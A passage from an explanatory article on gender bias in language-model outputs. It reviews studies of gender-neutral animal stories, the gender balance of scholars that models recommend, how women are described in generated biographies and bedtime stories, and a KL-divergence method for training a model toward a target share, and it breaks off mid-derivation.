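Gillespie concludes that the developers had almost certainly intervened. "Rileyself" is fairly good evidence, since a model that only imitated ordinary writing would be unlikely to produce it. But he had no access to the companies' training methods, and the tools did not avoid gender everywhere. When he asked them for a story about someone who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook, 195 of 200 main characters were female.

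The frequent use of "they" did not lead to stories about non-binary people's lives. None of the sketches gave gender identity as the reason for the bullying.

### Talking animals

The largest study of unstated gender is *Neutrality Bites*, by Finkley, Li and Walsh. They gave six models the beginning of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked them to continue it in up to three sentences. The prompts combined seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) with four places (farm, kitchen, river and store). They ran each combination 50 times per model at each of three temperatures, or two for Claude, which produced 23,800 stories.

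A coreference program picked out the pronouns that referred to the animal. Stories that called the animal "it" or "they", or only repeated its name, counted as neutral.

Overall, 57.2% of the stories were neutral, 40.6% had a male animal and 2.2% had a female one. The last column of the table leaves out the neutral stories.

| Model | Neutral | Male | Female | Female share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
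| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |

More than half of the female animals were cats, including all nine of Mistral's. Claude was the only model that wrote at least one female character for every animal. The female share varied little with temperature, staying between 1.6% and 2.8% in all four settings.

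The true female share may be even lower. Finkley and colleagues checked the program's labels by hand on 200 stories, 50 for each label. The published error rates imply that 10 of the 50 stories labelled female were really neutral. If the same proportion held across all the stories labelled female, and nobody corrected the labels, about 1.7% of all the stories had a female animal.

Almost none of the neutral stories can be read as having a non-binary character. The models used "it" in about 38% of all stories, only the animal's name in 19%, and "they" for a single character in two stories.

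### Which stories belong in the denominator

If n is the share of neutral texts and s is the female share of the gendered ones, then:

female share of all texts = s × (1 − n)

In the animal stories, 42.8% of texts gave the character a gender and 5.0% of those characters were female, so about 2.2% of all the stories had a female character. This share of all texts shows how often a reader will meet a female character, while the share of gendered texts shows which gender the model favors when it states one. The share of all texts can be low because few texts state a gender or because few of the gendered characters are female. Since 57.2% of the stories were neutral, even an equal split of the rest would give only 21.4% female characters, so comparing the share of all texts with 50% would be a mistake.

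The human baseline comes from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project that Walsh also worked on. It gave 1,327 people nearly the same story to finish. But they saw only the version set at a river, where the models were more gender-neutral than in other settings.

| Stories | Neutral | Male | Female | Female share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all four settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
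| Models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

*Neutrality Bites* reports that models were about one-sixth as likely as people to create a female animal (2.2% against 13.4%). The gap falls to a factor of 4.8 in the river stories alone, and to about 3 in the river stories that give the animal a gender. These gaps are still large, but the human respondents were readers of The Pudding who volunteered online, and other people might have written more or fewer female animals.

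The format also favours neutral wording, because three sentences are easy to write without a pronoun. By contrast, in the roughly 300 popular children's books that The Pudding examined, only about 2% of the animals were called "it", and "they" hardly ever appeared. Models would probably assign gender more often in full-length stories too, but nobody knows whether the additional gendered animals would be as overwhelmingly male.

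### Does neutral wording erase women?

Finkley and colleagues argue that a model looks fair when it avoids gender, but its remaining gendered characters are nearly all male, so female characters almost disappear. They say readers then lose the chance to see themselves in a story or to empathise with people unlike them. They want models to spread different genders, including non-binary ones, across characters instead of suppressing gender.

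The share of female animals fell from 13.4% to 2.8%, but neutral wording explains only part of the fall. If the models had been as neutral as they were in the river stories but had divided the gendered animals between male and female as people did, female animals would have been 8.7% of the total. The rest of the fall comes from the models making animals male more often than people did when they assigned a gender.

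The shortage of female dogs is the clearest case that too much neutrality can't explain. In the river stories, models referred to dogs neutrally less often than people did (35.9% compared with 43.3%). Yet across all settings, only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs (0.6%) were female, compared with 12.7% in the human stories.

Cats fit the argument much better. Judging from the published figures, more than four in ten cats with a stated gender were female, but models left about 82% of cats neutral. If models had given cats a gender as often as they did dogs, with the same split, there would have been several times as many female cats. So neutral wording does seem to hide female characters where a model would otherwise have written them.

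Using less neutral wording does not by itself correct the gender imbalance. GPT-5.1 was neutral in 33% of stories, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, but its female share was also lower, at 1.8% compared with 2.8%. Its share of male animals was higher by enough to account for both decreases. The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that neutral wording was mainly replacing female characters.

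It is also unclear whether developers caused the neutrality. *Neutrality Bites* only speculates that they did, and its starting hypothesis was that developers had not trained their models specifically for animal stories. In Seattle's Child's *Why are all the bears boys?*, Walsh said that if neutrality is how companies are trying to reduce bias, it isn't working.

Another explanation is ordinary English usage. The Associated Press style guide, as quoted by Editor & Publisher, told journalists not to use a personal pronoun for an animal unless its sex was established or it had a name. The animals in the prompt had no established sex or name. A general policy of avoiding gender should also affect all the animals, yet models were neutral for 98.7% of birds at the river and only 35.9% of dogs. People were also neutral most often for birds.

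The results of *Neutrality Bites* may not carry over to human characters, since it has no comparison with stories about people, and assistants writing about workers often produce mostly women. In a German-language test of eight models, *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), even the most neutral model left gender unclear in only 9% of its descriptions of a person. This may be partly because German grammar makes gender harder to leave out. Claude made 93% of the people it described female.

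### Neutral wording as a correction

Neutral wording is reasonable when the text is about a real person whose gender the model doesn't know. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering, gives the example of a user who mentions a partner called Parker. A model summarised the message using "an individual" and "their partner". Guessing "he" or "she" would have risked an error, and balancing such guesses across many users would not have made any of them more accurate.

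In fiction, neutral wording can allow for non-binary people, whom a target of half women and half men excludes. It can also reduce the number of male characters. OLMo 3 made 11.5% of its animals male, far below the human figure of 39.8%. Finkley and colleagues welcome gender-neutral language in general but object to treating these stories as inclusive. The near absence of "they" supports their objection, since calling a pig "it" doesn't make a story more inclusive of non-binary readers, and the word is usually an insult when applied to a person.

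Of 198 love stories that Gillespie collected, 20 did not specify the pronouns of one or both characters, but only one was clearly about a same-sex couple. He thinks such ambiguity does "no real political work", because readers will assume the couple is straight. He adds that users could ask for something else, but many accept the default, and the visibility of same-sex couples also matters for readers who would never ask.

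Whether neutral wording corrects a gender skew depends on whom readers imagine. Lindquist, Renström and Gustafsson Sendén (2018), in *Reducing a Male Bias in Language?*, had 411 people in the US read about an applicant for a job as an estate agent, then pick the applicant's photograph from two women and two men. The share who picked a man depended on the wording:

| Wording | Picked a man |
|---|---|
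| "They" | 68.4% |
| "The applicant" | 62.1% |
| "Ze", a newly coined pronoun | 49.5% |
| "He/she" | 44.0% |

The last two shares were not significantly different from half. If generated stories worked the same way, readers would imagine about two men for every woman when a model called every character "they". That would be closer to parity than stories with only men, but still well short of it. Women and men hold the job in the study in about equal numbers, at least in Sweden, so the result may not apply to jobs held mostly by one gender. Readers might well imagine a nurse of unstated gender as a woman. The photographs also gave participants no way to choose a non-binary person.

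Results from other experiments differ on how strong this male default is. In one described by Jäggi and colleagues, the photographs included people with less typical gender expression, and readers of "they" spread their choices about evenly. In French, Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, found that nouns with no gender marking left some male bias, and that forms showing both genders, such as *un·e enfant* (a child), worked better. But they also cite a French study in which every gender-fair form tested led readers to estimate that groups were 49% to 50% women.

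An adult reading a children's story aloud may supply the gender that the text leaves out. In *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, DeLoache, Cassidy and Carpenter (1987) recorded mothers looking at picture books with their toddlers. The mothers referred to 95% of the characters of indeterminate gender as male. Habits may have changed since then, but if they haven't, children will hear many of the characters that a model leaves neutral called "he".

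## Real people: whose names models give

When a user asks for the names of some physicists, the model only selects from people who already exist, rather than inventing a character and assigning a gender as it would in a story. Anyone can check each name, and the pool of people who could have been listed has its own gender balance.

A model's list of names can include people who don't exist or don't fit the request. The selection can also be skewed even when every name is correct, for example if a fifth of the people in a field are women but the model repeatedly lists ten men.

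### Questions with one right answer

Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so a question about who won it has one right answer, and no target distribution applies. Researchers can still compare how often a model is right about women and about men.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by asking who had founded each company on a Forbes list of start-ups, who had won each Nobel Prize since 1901, and who had won the Oscars for best actor and best actress. They ran each question five times at each of three temperatures. They expected the models to invent names most often for the start-ups, because there was less information online about the founders.

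GPT-3.5's answers showed gender disparities, and male names became more common as the models invented more names. If a model credits a man with founding a company that a woman founded, its answer is false and leaves out the woman. GPT-4 was more accurate, and its answers were more representative of the correct ones, but disparities remained, notably in the questions it declined to answer.

The scoring could miss some errors because it accepted any answer with the right last name. "Pierre Curie" would have passed for Marie Curie's 1911 prize.

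### How the request decides the pool

Most requests for names ask for a few examples out of many, so many different lists would be correct. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are women, and women are more common among the younger ones. The number of women to expect in a list of ten depends on what the user asked for:

| Request | Relevant pool | Women in the pool | Women expected among ten names |
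|---|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers in the field | All 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 2 |
| Ten early-career researchers | 300 people | 105 (35%) | 3 or 4 |
| Ten senior researchers | 700 people | 95 (14%) | 1 or 2 |
| The ten most cited researchers | Those ten people | Possibly none | Possibly none |

The last request has one right answer for a given database and date, so if the ten people in that answer are all men, a list with two women is wrong. A list with no women is not wrong for the first request, and ten names drawn at random would include no women about 11% of the time.

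Users often ask for "leading" or "important" researchers, but these words don't clearly specify any of these pools. The audits below mostly used such words, so part of any gap between the models' lists and the field may come from the wording of the request.

The audits also suggest that the request can affect which names appear more than the choice of model does. For *Whose Name Comes Up? III*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 queries to 43 models, asking for 1, 5 or 10 professors in six disciplines. How closely the lists matched the population of scholars depended mainly on the field, seniority and number of names requested.

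Some of the effect of list length is probably arithmetic. If 20% of a field are women, a list of just one man is 20 percentage points from the field's shares, and a list of just one woman is 80 points away. When each list is scored separately, a model that always names a man does better than one that names a woman a fifth of the time. Comparing short lists with the field requires pooling them first.

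### Audits of recommended scholars

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (January 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and, separately, 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI, repeating each request three times. They reported no significant gender skew. The gender shares among the scholars the models named were almost identical to those in a reference list, and both were mostly men.

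The reference list also held 50 scholars per area, whom the researchers chose by citations and their own judgement. The result therefore shows only that the famous scholars named by the models had about the same gender balance as those chosen by the researchers, not whether either list matched the gender balance of the field.

The test could also miss large differences. If one list of 50 had seven women and another had two, a standard chi-square test would not find the difference significant. Tian and colleagues treat their non-significant result as grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that models favour men, but such a result cannot support that conclusion. In the related task of recommending papers, only 3% to 20% of the models' suggestions counted as correct.

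Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, compared the physicists that models name with the field as a whole. They asked six open models for names of physicists three times a day for a month, then looked up the names in the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS), which cover 468,090 authors. A program inferred gender from first names.

Men made up 70% to 90% of the names in most cases. On average, the gender split roughly matched the APS records, though men were somewhat over-represented and women slightly so. Both could be over-represented because the total also includes names that the program labelled neutral or couldn't classify, and the models gave fewer of those.

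When asked for the five most influential physicists, four of the six models named only men. This is weaker evidence than a month of queries suggests, because at temperature 0 three of those four models returned the same five names every time, so each contributed only one list. A random draw of five people from a field with 14% women would also be all male 47% of the time.

Four models named a higher share of women in physics education research, where women are 32% of APS authors, than in condensed matter and materials physics, where they are 14%. Two of the larger models also over-represented women when asked for physicists with a similar profile to a given woman, although that person's gender should not matter.

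A model can name only the people it recalls, so a gender skew can come from whom it recalls or from which of those people it names. *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) studied recall by testing whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 100,000 physicists. Recognition rose strongly with citations and similar measures of impact, and the models significantly under-recognised women.

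*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which seven models recommended physicians mainly on ratings and price. The models also slightly favoured female names, though this preference never appeared in their explanations. A model could therefore lean slightly towards women when the user supplies the candidates and still list mostly men when it has to recall names itself. No single experiment has compared these two tasks in the same field.

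### Should a list follow the field, fame or parity?

A model should choose names by fame when the user asks for famous people. A list of the most cited physicists, for example, would misinform the user if it were altered for balance. However, citations are not a neutral measure of merit. Physics Today's *physics papers authored by women are cited less than those by men* reports on a study of this citation gap. One proposed cause is that physicists may cite people they know or have heard at conferences. A model that recommends the most cited physicists when a user asks for good ones repeats the gap, and its recommendations may bring the same people more citations.

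**The field's shares** of women and men are a suitable target when a user asks for examples, such as some physicists who work on magnets. If a model matches those shares, every researcher has roughly the same chance of being named, and the lists together give a fair picture of who does the work. As with labour statistics, the right figures can be hard to find, and following them may help preserve the imbalance.

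**Parity** makes most sense when the list is meant to show who can do the work. A teacher who wants ten physicists for a classroom poster can include five women without saying anything false, since the poster isn't presented as a representative sample. But unlike invented characters, real people gain or lose by being named. If women are 20% of a field and get half the places, each woman is on average four times as likely to appear as each man. That may be a reasonable way to offset years of neglect, but it is harder to defend if the list is used to decide who gets a job interview. Parity could also lead to the same few well-known women getting far more invitations than they can accept.

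These reasons favour choosing names by the criterion in the request if there is one, and otherwise matching the gender balance of the field. Users could still ask for equal numbers of women and men. When a request uses a vague word like "leading", the answer could include the criterion used, so that the user can choose another.

### Names added to reach a quota

A model told to include more women may invent some, or add women who don't fit the request. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) found direct evidence of invented names in *Whose Name Comes Up? II*. They asked 22 models to name 100 leading physicists, then repeated the request with conditions on gender. A smaller share of the names matched an APS author when they asked for only women or for equal representation, but the share stayed high when they asked for only men. Conditions of any kind also led to more refusals.

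Physics has more than enough women to fill a list of 100, so the drop more likely occurs because the models can't recall enough of them. Condensed matter physics alone has about 86,000 APS authors, and 14% of that is some 12,000 women. Factuality also fell when Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for physicists with few citations, so the obscurity of the people requested probably accounts for at least part of the drop.

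Some unmatched names belong to real physicists, because the APS records end in 2020 and omit physicists who publish elsewhere. If women are more common among recent entrants, the records will omit a larger share of women than of men. The matching can also count an invented name as real if any of the hundreds of thousands of authors in the records has a similar one. The drop is therefore good evidence that the lists became less reliable, but not a measure of how many women were invented.

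The evidence on unsuitable names is indirect. The table gives averages across the 22 models for requests with no condition on gender. The diversity score ranges from 0 (all the matched names have the same gender label) to 1 (the labels are evenly spread).

| Request | Names found in APS records | Names that met the criterion | Gender diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter physicists | 90% | 59% | 0.58 |
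| Physics education researchers | 82% | 48% | 0.67 |
| Senior physicists | 90% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Early-career physicists | 73% | 15% | 0.87 |

The early-career lists were the most diverse and the least accurate, and most of the people on them had been publishing for too long to qualify. So models do fill a list with real people who don't meet the criteria when they can't produce enough who do. They may do the same to meet a quota of women, but this is conjecture, because the published results for the gender conditions cover only whether the names existed, not whether the women were leading physicists.

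The risk in short lists is also conjecture, because the experiment tested gender conditions only on lists of 100. Five well-known women in physics are much easier to recall than 50, so a balanced list of ten may be as accurate as an unbalanced one, or nearly so. The experiment also relied on explicit instructions from a user and doesn't show whether a model trained towards balance would invent people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recall more people.

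Web search doesn't remove the conflict between factuality and gender diversity. In tests on two Gemini 2.5 models, search left factuality about the same or slightly better but made the lists less diverse by gender. Also asking for diversity made the lists more diverse again but lowered factuality. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend a system that generates candidates, matches them to real people and records the evidence in separate steps. A developer who wants gender balance could select for it last, choosing only among people who passed the check and leaving the list short if too few women remain.

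## The difference between how often women appear and how they are described

A list of physicists or a set of stories can include equal numbers of women and men and still describe them differently. Portrayal covers the traits, achievements and activities that a text gives a person, and even the form of the name it uses. Here are two invented biographies of the kind a model might write when asked for an engineer:

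- Maria Lopez overcame years of doubt to become an engineer. Her empathy inspires her colleagues, and at weekends she mentors girls and teaches yoga.
- Martin Lopez is an engineer who designed the brakes of a high-speed train. He holds four patents and plays basketball at weekends.

Neither text is insulting or implausible. But if a model wrote 500 texts like each of them, half of the engineers it mentioned would be women, but it would describe only the men doing engineering. This is also a distributional bias, and counting women and men would not detect it.

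### More women in the biographies

Mickel and colleagues studied how women were described, as well as how often they appeared, in their personas and biographies for 63 occupations. Among the texts that their pronoun rule could classify, women outnumbered men on average in all three models. In most occupations, the share of women was also higher than in US labour statistics for 2024.

The share of women was higher in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 than in the older GPT-3.5. In male-dominated occupations, GPT-3.5 often wrote about few women, while GPT-4o-mini was more likely to make women the majority. Female-dominated occupations did not move towards parity, and many had at least 90% women. The share hardly changed in manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter, which fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that stereotypes still predict how occupations rank by their share of women.

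Non-binary people were almost absent. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 wrote about none in any of the 63 occupations, and GPT-4o-mini wrote about none in 35. Only 12 occupations exceeded 1.6%, which Mickel and colleagues give as the non-binary share of the US population. The survey behind that figure counted transgender and non-binary people together, so the right benchmark is lower. With about 200 texts per occupation, 1.6% is only about three people, so chance could easily determine which occupations exceed it.

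### Comparing the descriptions

To compare portrayal, Mickel and colleagues asked whether the women in texts from open prompts resemble the women a model describes when a prompt asks for a woman. Their method, called GAS(P), has five steps:

1. Keep the occupations in which women and men each make up at least 10% of the texts from open prompts. Fewer than 36 of the 63 passed, and the number varied by model.
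2. Repeat each open prompt until there are at least 100 texts about each gender, which took about 1,000 runs on average. Collect another 100 per gender from prompts that ask for a woman or a man.
3. For each occupation, find the words that distinguish texts about women from texts about men. Do this separately for the two kinds of prompt.
4. Remove the pronouns, which are bound to differ, and convert the remaining words to embeddings.
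5. Measure whether the women's words from open prompts are closer to the words from prompts for a woman or from prompts for a man. Do the same with the men's words.

The third step gives each word a score:

z = (log odds of the word in texts about women − log odds in texts about men) / standard error

A word distinguishes women if its z-score is at least 1.96, and the same test with the genders swapped finds the words that distinguish men. Rare words can produce erratic scores, so the method combines the counts with background counts from general English and from the generated texts. An earlier method without the general English counts tended to pick out words such as "the" and "be".

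The fifth step uses the Chamfer distance, which measures how far one list of words is from another. For each word in list C, it finds the closest word in list T, then averages those distances:

CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) Σ min d(c, t), summed over the words c in C, with the minimum taken over the words t in T

Here |C| is the number of words in C, and d is the cosine distance between two embeddings. It is 0 when they point the same way and can reach 2 when they point in opposite directions. If F and M are the word lists from prompts that ask for a woman and a man, the Subset Representational Bias Score of a list S is:

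Δ(S) = CH(S, F) − CH(S, M)

The score is negative when S is closer to the women's list and positive when it is closer to the men's. The example below uses words that Mickel and colleagues found in GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of engineers, but the distances are invented.

| Words from open prompts | Distance to nearest word in F | Distance to nearest word in M |
|---|---|---|
| Women: "empowered" | 0.5 | 0.7 |
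| Women: "young" | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Men: "startup" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Men: "technical" | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The women's words have average distances of 0.55 and 0.75, so their score is −0.20. The men's words have averages of 0.75 and 0.45, for a score of +0.30.

In the real data, women's scores were negative and men's scores were higher for every occupation tested in all three models. The differences were statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. Mickel and colleagues conclude that a model asked for a doctor's biography does not simply assign a gender at random to otherwise similar biographies.

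### Empathy, diversity and basketball

To see what the differences were, Mickel and colleagues grouped the distinguishing words into 1,500 clusters of similar words. About 90% of the clusters were at least 50% more common for one gender, but that figure means little because the method had selected words that differed by gender. They looked at 30 clusters that had this imbalance and appeared in at least three occupations for each model.

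Most of the 30 clusters were associated with women, including those around "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "diversity", "advocate", "inspire" and "awards". A cluster with "sports" and "basketball" was associated with men. One cluster contained "woman" and "female", but no matching cluster for men met the criteria. Linguists call this markedness, meaning that writers mention a person's gender when it departs from an assumed default, which in English is usually male.

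For software engineers, GPT-4o-mini's distinguishing words for women across both kinds of prompt included "barriers", "resilience", "imposter" and "mentorship", while those for men included "gaming", "startup", "code" and "cycling". Men were also described in stereotyped terms, and Llama 3.1's list for them included "introverted", "beard", "hoodies" and "messy".

### Weaknesses of the score

The score measures whether a model distinguishes women from men in the same way with both kinds of prompt. It does not measure harm, so a model that consistently described women as ambitious and men as gentle could score the same as one that did the reverse. The score also ignores how common a word is once it passes the test, so a word that appears in 5% of women's biographies counts as much as one that appears in 60%.

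Names may account for part of the result. Mickel and colleagues removed names before clustering, but they mention removing only pronouns before calculating the score. The published word lists for GPT-4o-mini's software engineers include "alice", "ava" and "female" for women, and "lucas", "nathaniel" and "male" for men. If the score included such words, two sets of biographies that differed only in names and gender labels would still have opposite scores. The clusters are therefore better evidence than the score that the descriptions differ in more than names and gender labels.

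The researchers also can't have run the published pseudocode for the score, because, unlike the definition in the text, it can never produce a negative number.

The study drops occupations with less than 10% of either gender, which leaves out the most skewed ones, such as nurse. It also has no human baseline. Biographies of real female engineers may also mention barriers more often than biographies of men, so the study can't show whether the models exaggerate the difference or copy it.

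Mickel and colleagues also report that the scores moved further apart from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, which would mean that portrayal became more gendered as the share of women rose. The evidence for this is weak. The p-values were 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men, and neither would pass a standard correction for running two tests. The set of occupations that qualified also differed between the models. GPT-4o-mini's word lists for software engineers are much longer, and a longer list makes it easier to find a close match.

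### GPT-3's stories

Models also portrayed men and women differently when they still wrote mostly about men. In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) had GPT-3 continue sentences about 2,154 characters from 402 contemporary novels. Each sentence named a character but contained no "he" or "she". Both the generated stories and excerpts from the original books had more male characters than female ones.

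GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a woman in one continuation and a man in another. Lucy and Bamman used these cases to assemble 7,334 pairs of stories with the same opening sentence but main characters of different genders. The prompt therefore could not explain any difference between the stories in a pair.

A program sorted the stories' vocabulary into 50 topics, so an average topic took up 2% of the text. Family took up 1.4 percentage points more of the stories about women than of those about men, but only 0.7 points more in the matched pairs, so the opening sentences explained about half of the gap. The gap for appearance shrank only from 0.7 points to 0.6. Politics, war and machines were more common in stories about men.

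Lucy and Bamman also scored the verbs and adjectives attached to each character. Women scored higher for appearance and lower for power, even in the matched pairs. They did not score lower for intellect, and the matched pairs showed no significant difference. Starting the prompt with a verb that suggested thinking made characters more intellectual, but starting it with a powerful verb did not make them more powerful.

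The matched pairs don't show whether GPT-3 wrote about war because it had already made the character a man, or chose a male character because the story was already about war. In the second case, changing the pronouns afterwards would produce female soldiers without changing the plots.

### Surnames for men, first names for women

How a text names people is part of how it portrays them, and researchers can count it directly. A surname usually hides a person's gender and sounds formal, while a first name usually reveals gender and suggests familiarity. In *Gender biases in GPT-4 short biographies*, De Cesare (2026) had GPT-4 write three biographies of each of 140 eminent Italian and French people, half of them women, and compared the names used in them with those in the same people's Wikipedia entries. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* provides another comparison with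 human-written text.

| Text | Full name | Surname only | First name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, women | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| GPT-4, men | 32% | 66% | 2% |
| Wikipedia, women | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Wikipedia, men | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Reddit, female politicians | 41% | 22% | 25% |
| Reddit, male politicians | 17% | 70% | 2% |

The GPT-4 and Wikipedia rows leave out the Italian habit of putting a feminine article before a woman's surname, as in *la Loren*. The Reddit rows don't add up to 100% because some comments used nicknames or other forms.

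GPT-4 used first names for men mostly in passages about childhood and family, but for women it also used them in passages about work. For example, it called the Nobel laureate Rita Levi-Montalcini "Rita" when describing how she set up a home laboratory. However, the overall gap in surname use between men and women was smaller in GPT-4's biographies than in the Wikipedia entries, at just under 25 percentage points compared with 43.

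De Cesare nevertheless concludes that GPT-4 amplifies some human biases, because it produced every biography of a man but failed to produce 18 of the 210 biographies of women. The failures involved six women, most of them engineers or chemists, who all had Wikipedia entries. GPT-4 typically replied that it had no information about them, which was better than inventing their biographies. But De Cesare did not match the women and men by profession or fame, so these women may have been more obscure than anyone on the men's list.

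### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Portrayal can also depend on who will hear a story. *Once Upon a Bias* had 16 models write bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. The prompts also varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin, and the experiment produced 62,873 usable stories of roughly 100 to 200 words. The researchers counted words for agency (action and achievement) and communion (warmth and connection).

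After adjustment for the model, storyteller and country, agency words were 8.5% more common in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, and communion words were 6.7% less common. The direction was the same for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries. The ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons on average across models, and about 49% higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest shift.

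These differences are consistent but small. At the reported rates, a 150-word story contains about 4.8 agency words for a daughter and 5.2 for a son, a difference too small for a parent to notice in one story. A child who hears hundreds of these stories might still absorb the pattern, though the experiment did not test this.

The word counts also may not reliably reflect what happens in the stories. Three people rated 50 pairs of stories, and their ratings matched the counts fairly well for communion (a correlation of 0.67) but poorly for agency (0.25, not clearly different from zero). The counts cover every character, and a story for a daughter need not be about a girl. The experiment therefore shows that models adjust their vocabulary to the listener's gender, but it does not show how they describe women.

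### Which differences do harm?

Mickel and colleagues use social science research to classify several of the word differences as harmful. They argue that "empathy" repeats a stereotype, that "inspire" and "awards" suggest individual effort is enough to overcome unfair systems, and that "diversity" and "advocate" make women responsible for fairness. The argument is weaker for "awards" than for some of the other words, because a biography that mentions a woman's awards also presents her as competent, and removing them would hardly help her. Mickel and colleagues did not ask readers how the texts affected them.

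People often disagree with researchers about what counts as a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Americans about 80 everyday objects. More than half of respondents linked 13 of the objects with one gender, such as handbags with women. Nobody linked 18 others with a gender, including keyboards, although earlier research had treated keyboards as stereotypically male.

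Wang and colleagues then tested the effects of mistakes in a photo search, such as wrongly detecting an oven in a picture of a woman. Among 600 participants, one exposure to stereotypical mistakes had no significant immediate effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. In a separate test, women rated such mistakes about one point more harmful than neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 9, while men saw no clear difference.

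Generated text may have stronger effects than mislabelled photos. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that stereotyped character descriptions from GPT-3.5 increased participants' gender bias in a decision task, while neutral descriptions eliminated it. The researchers prompted the model for each kind of description, so the result is better evidence of how portrayal can affect bias than of how ordinary output affects it.

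### Would fewer women be better?

Mickel and colleagues warn that raising the number of women without changing how models describe them may spread stereotypes. They are right arithmetically. If 30% of a model's stories about female engineers contain a stereotype, then raising the number of those stories from 200 to 500 out of 1,000 stories about engineers raises the number with a stereotype from 60 to 150.

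But the number of women described without the stereotype also rises, from 140 to 350, and the proportion described with it stays the same. A reader who judges female engineers by the typical example would therefore get the same impression as before. Returning to 20% would remove 90 stereotyped women along with 210 others. It would not change how the remaining women are described, and it would restore the male default.

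The calculation assumes that raising the share of women doesn't change how they are described, which nobody has tested here. A model trained to mention more women might treat their gender as the point of the story and write more about barriers and inspiration. It might also learn to write about women in ordinary roles. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini can't settle this, because the two models differ in many other ways. A proper test would change the share in one model and compare how it describes women before and after.

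Mentioning too few women and stereotyping them are separate faults, so *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) measures omission separately from subordination and stereotyping. Portrayal can also change while the number of women stays the same, as it did in the essays a model wrote for *Contaminated Collaboration*. With a neutral prompt, the proportion of sentences showing agency was nearly equal for men (61%) and women (59%). With a deliberately biased prompt, the figure for women fell to 29%, while the figure for men was 63%.

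## Training a model to produce a chosen share

Most post-training methods score one text at a time, so a developer who wants half of a model's biographies to be about women needs another way to state the goal. Khalifa and colleagues developed one in 2020 and used it to move a small model most of the way to its target. A newer method by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to the target when the model answers a short question, but it fails when the model writes a story.

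### Why a reward for each text cannot ask for half

In reinforcement learning, a program gives each text a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Suppose every biography of a woman earns the reward r₁ and every biography of a man earns r₂. If μ is the share of women, then:

average reward = μ r₁ + (1 − μ) r₂

This is a straight line in μ, so its highest point is always at one end. The best share is 100% if women's biographies receive a higher reward and 0% if men's do. Khalifa and colleagues note that rewarding female biographies would create a bias in the opposite direction.

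Equal rewards don't help, because a model then scores as well when women are 7% of the people it mentions as when they are 50%. Equal rewards also don't encourage variety. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a reward of 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for all others. A model that repeats one acceptable text gets the same perfect score as a model that writes thousands of different acceptable texts.

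### The nearest model with the right share

Khalifa and colleagues first require the expected value of φ(x) to equal the target, here 0.5, where φ(x) is 1 if the text x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Many models would satisfy this, including a useless one that alternates between two memorised biographies, one of a woman and one of a man. They therefore also require the new model to differ as little as possible from the original.

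They measure the difference by KL divergence. If a(x) is the probability of a text under the original model and p(x) its probability under the new one, then:

D(p‖a) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/a(x)), summed over all texts x

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the original is the average, over texts generated by the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for the text to the original model's. It is 0 if the two models are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

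For a feature that is either 0 or 1, splitting the texts by gender gives the answer. Let m be the original share of women and μ the new share. The divergence is then the sum of four terms:

D(p‖a) = μ ln(μ/m) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − m)) + μ D₁ + (1 − μ) D₂

D₁ measures how much the new model's biographies of women differ from the original model's, and D₂ does the same for men. The target fixes the first two terms. The last two can't be negative, and they are zero if the new model writes about each gender exactly as the original did. The model that meets the target and stays nearest to the original therefore changes only how often women appear.

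This ideal model would therefore portray women the same way the original model does. If 30% of the original model's biographies of women contained a stereotype, 30% of the ideal model's biographies of women would too.

The ideal model has the form:

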